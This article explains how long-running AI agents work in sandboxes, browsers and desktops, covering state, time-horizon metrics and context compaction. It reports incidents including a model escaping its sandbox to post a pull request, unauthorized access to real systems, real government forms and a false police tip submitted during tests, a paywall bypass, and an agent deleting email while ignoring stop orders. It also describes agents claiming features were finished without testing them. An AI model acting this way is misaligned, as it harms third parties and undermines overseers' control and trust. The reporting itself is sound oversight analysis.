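# Long-running AI agent sessions in sandboxes and virtual desktops: state, subtasks and oversight

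## What a persistent agent session is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop until it judges its task done or someone stops it. Each action is one tool call, such as a shell command, a click or a web request. Early agents mostly worked for a few minutes while a person watched. Companies now run agents for hours or days inside containers (isolated compartments on a server), browsers and virtual desktops, often unwatched, and some of these agents start others to help. A session is one continuing piece of such work. It is persistent if, as *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes, it can recover from failures and resume where it left off, even after the model has run out of room for text or the underlying machine has changed. The people responsible for a persistent session cannot read every step as it happens, so they depend on how engineers set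 up what it records, what the agent can reach and who can stop it.

Suppose a programmer wants to move a small invoicing program from Python to Rust. At six in the evening, she gives an agent the code and the existing tests, with a single instruction to port the program and make the tests pass. Then she goes home.

A program called the harness sends her instruction to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model responds by proposing an action, in this case listing the files. The harness runs that command in the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what anything inside it can reach, and collects the output. It then calls the model again with the instruction, the first action and the result, and the model picks the next action, perhaps opening the longest file. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into commands. The model retains nothing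 between calls, so the harness has to send the accumulated text each time.

A few hundred rounds later, the Rust version compiles, but some tests fail because Python's built-in rounding rounds 2.5 to 2 and Rust's rounds it to 3. The model could write its own rounding function, fetch a library from the internet, or edit the tests until they pass, and nobody decided beforehand which it should do. Shortly before 4 a.m., the model returns a message with no tool call, reporting that the port is finished, and the harness ends the loop.

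### Workflows, and what they gave the overseer

The programmer could have used the same model in a workflow by writing a script that prompts it to translate each file on a list into Rust, compiles the translation, runs the tests, saves the result, and stops after the last file. In its advice to developers, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the work. Predefined code paths direct a workflow, while an agent directs its own process and tool use. The model may do equally hard work in either. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* adds that many real systems mix the two. A scripted pipeline can contain one step in which an agent works freely for six hours, and an overseer learns very little about that step from the label "workflow".

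When the steps run in a fixed order, an overseer can do much of her job before anything runs. She can read the porting script and know what kinds of action it takes, since each is a line of code. The exception is the Rust code that the model writes, which runs when the tests do, so even the workflow needs a sandbox. The script can also pause between steps for a check, such as after compiling to show her the changes, and it will reach that point every time. It stops when the list of files runs out, so if it is still going at noon, something has broken.

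An agent session has no fixed list of actions, no steps with a set meaning and no predefined end unless somebody builds them in. A shell tool can run any command the sandbox permits, so a list of the agent's tools doesn't show everything it can do. Action 212 may tidy some spacing or delete a failing test, and a reviewer has to recognise the risky action as it happens. The model also judges when the work is finished, and Osmani reports that models grade their own work too generously, answering "yes" to "are you done?" more often than they should.

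An agent can also fail to stop when it should. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for very long runs that the company was testing internally. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on the public site GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted the pull request.

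In a workflow, the destination would have been set in code, and the contest's instructions could not have changed it. The more persistent model also removed an unplanned checkpoint. According to OpenAI, earlier models that ran into a sandbox limit stopped and went back to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model and later added a trajectory monitor, which judges the whole run so far as well as the next action.

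### The parts of a session and the state it leaves behind

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides a running agent into a session, a harness and a sandbox, which engineers can replace independently. The harness and the sandbox are the ones from the overnight port. Anthropic uses "session" to mean an append-only log of everything that happened, so programs can add entries but cannot change old ones. Since "session" also commonly means the whole piece of work, "session log" is a clearer name for the record.

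Anthropic first ran all three parts in a single container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Engineers also could not tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a packet or the container had died. Anthropic's later Managed Agents service keeps the log outside both the harness and the sandbox, so a new harness can read it and continue the work. With this design, the harness in the invoicing example could crash at one o'clock and the container at three, and the programmer would still find one continuous job in the morning.

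Where, then, is the state of the job? There are four places to look, and they behave differently.

The model's context is the text that the harness sends with each call. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information to use. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A night's worth of compiler output will overflow it, and the harness then has to drop older material or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

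The session log keeps information after it has dropped out of the model's context. Anthropic writes, "The session is not Claude's context window." If a compiler error from 7 p.m. is no longer in the context at 3 a.m., the harness can still fetch it from the log, and a reviewer will read the same log the next day. But the log contains only what the harness records. It includes a command's output, but may miss much of what a program does after the command leaves it running in the background.

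A session also includes the sandbox's files and processes, such as half-written Rust code, downloaded libraries and an unfinished test run. Files outlast any single call to the model, and the simplest long-running designs rely on that. Osmani describes a short script that repeatedly starts a fresh agent, which picks up from a task list and a progress file on disk. Processes are easier to forget. In one internal run at OpenAI, a model had so many stuck file searches that every shell command hung. It then issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, and only a timeout kept the command from executing.

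The last kind of state is on outside systems and includes sent messages, published packages, changed database records and spent money. Restoring the sandbox does not undo any of these. OpenAI closed the GitHub pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record submissions cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the method and built on it while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating the model on the same contest.

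These four can easily stop matching one another. If the sandbox fails at three and engineers restore its files from a midnight copy, the context still describes the files as they were at three, so the model will look for functions that no longer exist. If the model published a release at two, the release is still public, but the code behind it is gone. Anyone who offers to roll back a session therefore has to specify which of the four they will restore.

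### How long sessions run

"Long-running" can refer to the time an agent's process stays alive or to the difficulty of the work it can hold together, and Osmani treats these as separate engineering problems. (He adds a third sense, an agent with an identity and memory that outlive any one task.)

Public evidence on how long agents run comes mostly from companies' reports about themselves. Osmani cites more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in Anthropic's internal tests, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. He also cites a scientific solver that Claude Opus 4.6 built over a few days. OpenAI describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Total use is better documented than the length of single runs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures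 that OpenAI published in November, which show that agent running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. The higher figure is about 46 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

The most quoted number in this area measures difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,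 and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent gets six independent runs at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, and if the curve is shallow that point lies far below h. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an extreme case from METR's older task suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, and 27 minutes at 80%.

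A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in perhaps an afternoon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so combining small tasks does not make a longer one. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

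The horizons have lengthened quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May it measured Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

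Horizons are hard to estimate at the long end of the curve. A suite needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves to show where success falls to one half, and Lee explains that Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest that METR had. With few failures, very different horizons fit the data about equally well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans take on them are more often guessed than measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

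METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks give models more room to fail, but Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates, so "about a week" is best read as a rough figure. The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue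 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Well before this, critics had doubted that much about real work can be inferred from horizons. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them, they involve no other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. The last three differences seem the most serious for oversight, since an agent in a long session may well share machines with other agents, spend real money and do things that nobody can undo.

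Figures from inside the companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% where a person would need two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% where a person would need four to eight. Some of that improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. On these estimates, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person a few hours, far short of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, but these multiples are less reliable than the horizons because he extrapolated METR's results from a general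 capability index. METR says its human times are probably too long because the people it hires lack the context that someone in the job would have.

For the programmer deciding whether to leave the port running overnight, the internal figures are probably the better guide to whether it will be correct by morning, but they are little help in predicting how long the session will last. An agent that cannot make the tests pass may keep trying and changing things until it reaches a time limit, uses up its budget or is stopped by a person.

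## Containers, browsers and desktops as places to work

A long-running agent can damage only what it can reach, which depends first on where it works. An agent porting code from Python to Rust needs little more than a shell and some files, so a container is enough. An agent that books travel needs a browser, and one that uses an accounting program with no command line needs a whole desktop. People call all of these sandboxes, but they differ in how they isolate the agent from the host machine and in what state they preserve.

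### Containers and small virtual machines

Docker is the most widely used software for running containers. A Docker container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and hardware, gives these processes their own file tree, process list and network connections, and caps their memory and processor time. When the agent's code opens a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the host's kernel. All containers on the machine share that kernel, so a program that can trigger a flaw in it may be able to take over the host. Docker blocks some rarely used system calls, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

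An engineer can also undo the isolation even if the container software has no flaws. If she shares her home folder with the container to avoid copying the code, the agent can delete everything in that folder.

When a container stops, its processes end but its files stay. Docker keeps the changes in a layer on top of a fixed image, and deleting the container deletes that layer, so a programmer can discard unwanted changes by starting again from the image. Docker can list the files that differ from the image, but not which command changed them or in what order. Its log contains what the container's main program prints but generally doesn't include commands that a harness sends in from outside, so a reviewer has to find those in the session log.

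A user-space kernel puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. The best-known is gVisor, which Google released in 2018. It runs as an ordinary program and imitates Linux closely enough that most software runs on it unchanged. When the Rust compiler opens a file, gVisor handles most of the request itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who got through gVisor would control a process with few permissions and would still have to get past the host. gVisor slows programs down, especially a compiler that opens thousands of small files, and a few programs don't run at all. Files and processes persist as they do in Docker. gVisor can also log system calls, which gives far more detail than a list of changed files, but a night's work produces too many for anyone to read.

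A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's, and a small program on the host simulates a few devices, such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, can start a microVM in as little as 125 milliseconds, which makes it practical to use a fresh one for every session. Code that takes over the microVM's kernel still controls only that machine. The host can also save the disk and memory together, so a half-finished test run can continue from where it stopped, whereas a stopped Docker container ordinarily keeps only its files.

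A microVM is probably worth having for a company that runs strangers' code on shared servers. In practice, though, the type of isolation seems to have mattered less than mistakes in how people configured it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run with its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

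Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts four other cases that ended worse. All four happened in security tests that one outside partner built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A stronger barrier between the sandbox and its host would not have prevented this, because the traffic went out over a connection that was already open.

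A public taxonomy of agent sandboxes from March 2026 scores each layer of a sandbox separately. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, lists the taxonomy's seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit and 1 if the process inside can ignore it. It scores 2 if software enforces a limit that the process cannot bypass but an operator could reconfigure, and 3 if the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly. The top score, 4, means that the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network device.

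On this scale, a microVM with unrestricted internet access scores 4 for compute isolation and 0 for its network. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, so strong compute isolation does not make up for the open network. Nearly all of its scores for 26 products come from reading documentation rather than from hands-on tests. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier than as a ranking.

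### Browsers and virtual desktops

A remote browser runs on a server, usually inside a container or virtual machine, and the harness operates it over the network. The agent may read the page's text and name the button it wants, or it may look at an image of the page. A modern browser adds a second layer of isolation by running each site's code with few permissions, so that a hostile page cannot easily reach the computer. Both layers protect the machine that runs the browser.

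A browser's state is less visible than a folder of files. It includes open tabs, history, downloads and cookies. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and gets back with each request, and they usually keep a person logged in. An agent that opens a browser holding the right cookies can act as that person without seeing a password, and the login may last for weeks. An agent that starts with a fresh profile has no accounts, so somebody has to decide which ones to give it.

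The danger is greatest when the agent works in the user's own browser. Anthropic's help page for its Claude browser extension recommends a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also describes a password manager that fills in logins directly. This keeps the password out of the model's context, but the agent is still logged in afterwards.

In a full virtual desktop, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action such as "click at 640, 412" or a string of text to type. The harness passes this on as if it came from a mouse or keyboard, waits, and takes the next screenshot. This lets an agent use almost any program a person can, including old ones that no other software can control. However, the screenshot may be out of date by the time the agent acts. For example, if a dialog box opens after the screenshot, a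 click meant for "Cancel" can land on "Send".

Most virtual desktops run in a virtual machine, though a container with a simulated screen also works. Besides files and logins, they hold open windows, unsaved documents and clipboard contents, all of which affect what the next keystroke does. Suppose the harness crashes while the agent is halfway through typing an invoice into an accounting program. The session log shows that the agent had filled in the amount, but a new harness needs a fresh screenshot to show whether the form is still open. The screenshots also form a record that a person can follow without technical knowledge, but a program that deletes files in the background may leave no trace in them.

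| Environment | What isolates it | State that persists | Record it leaves | What a reset undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The host's kernel, which all containers share | Files until someone deletes the container; processes until it stops | Main program's output; list of changed files | Changes inside the container, but not in shared folders |
| Container with a user-space kernel | A second kernel in front of the host's | As for Docker | As for Docker, plus system calls if an engineer turns logging on | As for Docker |
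| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel and the processor's virtualization hardware | Disk; with a saved copy of memory, running processes too | Console output and the logs of programs inside | The whole machine, back to the saved copy |
| Remote browser | A container or virtual machine, plus the browser's own barriers | Cookies, logins, tabs, history, downloads | History; requests and screenshots if the harness saves them | The browser profile, but nothing on the sites |
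| Virtual desktop | Usually a virtual machine | Files, logins, open windows, unsaved documents, clipboard | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | The machine, but nothing the agent sent from it |

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) has been the standard test of desktop work. It set agents 369 tasks in real applications, and a script checked the state of the machine at the end of each. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Models have since improved a great deal, but most of those tasks took a person only a few minutes. OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, tests longer work, and scores on it depend heavily on whether agents get credit for partly finished tasks.

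Suppose a desktop job has 20 stages and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial score will average 95%, but it will complete the whole job only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). Real stages are not independent, since one wrong early entry can spoil everything after it, but the two scores can easily differ this much. The full-completion score is what matters to someone who wants to leave the agent alone overnight. Even a job scored as complete may contain errors, because a script that checks for 20 correct invoices can overlook a twenty-first that the agent entered by mistake, or an unwanted email it sent along the way.

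### Why the browser is the hard case

Suppose the programmer next asks an agent to prepare her tax return on a government website. She gives it a microVM and a fresh browser, so her own computer is safe. The agent enters a wrong figure, then files the return by pressing a button it mistakes for "save draft". The sandbox has worked correctly, but destroying the virtual machine won't undo the filing.

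When an agent ports code in a container, nearly all the work stays inside it, and the occasional outside action is easy to notice. In a browser, nearly every useful action is a request to someone else's server, and the agent often can't know what the server will do with it. Blocking most of the internet only partly helps. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not just the operation the customer intended. An agent allowed to read the tax office's website can generally submit forms there too.

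Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups real examples into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to bypass limits on a web-reading tool.

A practice task involving forms can easily lead to a real submission. According to Search Engine Journal, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times anyway, because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report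 to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish the task as given. That fits the first case, but Haiku seems to have misread what the button would do, and a model that never works around restrictions could make the same mistake.

Anthropic did not name the agency that received the real form. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic test model filed 20 visa applications, 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The department processed none of them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, dates the applications to May and August 2026 and attributes them to practice environments that failed to load. The dates conflict. PJ Media's account is more specific, and if it is correct, more than a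 year passed before the department heard about most of the forms.

The best-documented case is a false police tip, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page that had a tip form for an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Haiku wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

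The instructions did not forbid submitting forms. They ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, as Search Engine Journal reports, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* adds that they also ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive. Whoever wrote the instructions had presumably thought about how an agent might damage a website, which a false tip does not do. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. An invented tip would look the same to a detective whatever Claude intended.

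No detective saw this submission, because the site's filter marked it as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). (ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives 8 October, the day the two sides met.) The transcript was there all along, but Anthropic, which had been reviewing transcripts since July, began with its security tests and looked for less serious cases only later. One of TechRadar's complaints about the sandbox taxonomy is that it scores how well a system keeps logs but ignores how long an anomaly takes to reach a person, and that delay was what mattered in Philadelphia.

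Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and judged them significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. That seems fair as a description of the outcomes, since the police found no unauthorized access to their systems and no compromised data. But the police said their own safeguards had limited the harm, which did not make the act less serious, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further, describing "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told AI companies that they must notify affected parties and repair the harm, although PJ Media notes that it named no penalty for staying silent.

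The police seem to have the stronger argument on one point. A spam filter stopped the tip and the State Department did not process the visa forms. Anthropic controlled neither, and it cannot count on the next recipient to be as careful.

In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations. An earlier cutoff had covered only certain high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and restricted tools such as the one that fetches web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that the new blocking measures stopped all the reported cases in the company's tests. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only cases Anthropic already knew about.

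The cutoff has no end date. Anthropic says it will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour, and by late November 2026 it did not appear to have announced that. The rule covers internal evaluations, and Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products in the October report. The rule would not have prevented every reported case. In one, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model took a token that a state agency's public dashboard gives to any visitor and used it to query a database without paying. *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (The Business Times, 25 October 2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed that Claude bypassed a paywall to read aggregate voter counts in Georgia. Anthropic said Claude had not entered the registration system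 or changed any records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of one test, when access was still the default, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations.

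Tests on an offline copy of a website cannot show how an agent copes when the real site changes or breaks. Public benchmarks for web search generally run on the live internet instead. Some of the October cases began with such changes or failures, so a company that tests only on copies may not discover these problems until its customers encounter them.

Better models may reduce the need for such limits. On 24 November Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside the permitted area. Exame reports that Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly also reduced the attempts. Anthropic baited these scenarios and ran the models without the safeguards in its products, so the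 rates can't be assumed to hold in everyday use. But even at a 1% rate, a thousand such sessions would produce about ten violations. Anthropic also tells customers in its documentation not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control.

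## Carrying work past the limit of the context window

A stated rule can restrain a model only while the rule is in its context. In the overnight port, the programmer's instruction takes up a few lines at the start. By midnight, hundreds of file listings and compiler errors follow it. Developers measure this text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can take in about a million tokens at once, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex can take in 400,000. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of some long coding tests produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold.

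*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the window fills with tokens. The harness can therefore remove text both to stay within the limit and to help the model recall what remains.

### Four ways to make room

The most common method is compaction. When the context reaches a set size, the harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize the session so far. It then discards the old context and starts a new one with the system prompt (the text a developer attaches to every call), the summary and a request to continue. Anthropic's service does this at 150,000 tokens by default, while coding tools typically do so when the window is 90% to 95% full.

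A good summary keeps the goal, the main decisions, the names of the files in progress and the next step, but drops nearly all the raw output and much of the reasoning. In the port, it might record that the agent has fixed the rounding but leave out two earlier fixes that failed, so the agent may try them again. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) adds that compaction compresses the newest material along with the oldest, so coding agents spend time and tokens rediscovering what they had just learned. The next compaction summarizes this summary together with everything that came after it.

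Clearing old tool results is a narrower method. The harness replaces the output of earlier tool calls with a short placeholder and leaves everything else, including the record of each call. By default, Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three latest results. In He's example, an agent reads eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. Clearing works well there because the agent can reopen any review. It works less well for a web page that may have changed, and repeating a call that made a payment would make a second payment. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing for such cases.

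The agent can write notes to memory files outside the context and read them back later. The model decides what to write and when, using ordinary tool calls. The notes survive compaction and even the end of the session, but anything the model didn't write down is lost, and mistaken notes persist along with correct ones. A note has no effect until the agent reads it into the context, and the next compaction may drop that copy like any other text.

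In a context reset, the harness discards the whole context and starts a fresh agent with its instructions and a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent depends entirely on the handoff and what it can find in the files.

The details of compaction often seem to make little difference to benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues ran several models in the same harness and started compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at the higher thresholds but 0.38 at the lowest, where compaction was most frequent. None of the variants they tried, such as clearing tool results first or saving the full history to a file, beat a plain summary, and some were worse for particular models. When the small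 model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear change. The study covered only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting.

Salle and colleagues think these benchmarks are an easy test of compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is on disk, in files it can reread.

### Anthropic's two-part harness

Anthropic built a harness around such files in November 2025. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given only a brief request to build a copy of the claude.ai chat site, did not produce a production-ready site, even though compaction should in theory have let it continue indefinitely.

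Claude tended to attempt everything at once. It would run out of context partway through a feature and leave half-written code with no notes, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent would see that some features worked and declare the job finished. Claude also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. It would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and miss that the feature did not work for someone using the site.

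Anthropic compares the agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. It calls each shift a "session", although they all belong to one continuing job. In the first session, the agent writes a list of features, a progress file and a setup script that can start the site's server. It also makes a first commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. The list for the chat site had more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, each with steps for testing it. The agent marked all of them as failing.

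Every later shift follows the same routine:

1. Check the working folder, then read the progress file and the recent commits.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Run the setup script and check that the site's basic functions work, repairing them first if they don't.
4. Build the chosen feature.
5. Test it in a browser, clicking and typing as a user would, and mark it as passing only if it works.
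6. Commit the code with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

One feature is more likely to fit in a single context window, and if the window runs out, the agent leaves less work unfinished. A list with 140 entries still marked as failing makes it harder to mistake progress for completion. Anthropic reports that browser testing improved results dramatically, because Claude found bugs it could not see in the code. If a change goes wrong, the agent can use Git to return to a version that worked.

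An agent could also finish early by deleting entries from the list. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than a file of ordinary text. It also told the agents to change only the field that marks a feature as passing, and warned them strongly against removing or editing tests. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) note that the format itself does not prevent destructive edits. They add that when hundreds of features were listed at the start, later shifts had to carry out any mistaken design decisions in the list.

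Anthropic gives no figures for how much the harness helped. Some bugs got past the browser tests because Claude could not see certain pop-up messages. The agent that built a feature still decided whether it passed, so Anthropic later gave that job to a separate evaluator.

### Why Anthropic stopped using resets

The context resets that the harness relied on between shifts also kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work too early. The model tended to do this as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit that Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to stop it, because the same conversation continued in a shorter form. Anthropic found that a reset worked, since the new agent started with a nearly empty window, but resets also made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

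The habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the resets from its next harness and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In its post on Managed Agents, Anthropic wrote that the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's two written accounts agree on Opus 4.5. The speakers advise developers to test whether resets still help instead of deciding by the model's name.

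Only the resets became unnecessary. The later harness still used a written specification, shared files and tests in a browser. But removing resets has a drawback for someone overseeing the session. Each shift in the two-part harness opens with a prompt that the developers wrote, so a restriction in that prompt always reaches the model word for word. In a continuous session, a restriction that the user gave at the start lasts only if every summary includes it.

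### How restrictions get lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Yue says, in a statement quoted on Willison's weblog, that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to Yue. The agent began deleting old mail and carried on even though she ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting mail, but not why it ignored three new orders to stop.

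Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and nearly the same instruction, let the context grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had lost the restriction in 28 of those 30 sessions. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which the agent then did.

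That result could still have come from the length of the conversation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separates the effect of length from that of compaction. He tested seven models on rules such as sending email only to company addresses. None of them broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The model never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary.

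The model that writes the summary may matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, by only 6 points. Models tend to follow those norms without being told. The summaries in Chen's main tests were very short, however. When he raised the limit from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%, so a coding tool that allows several thousand words should do better.

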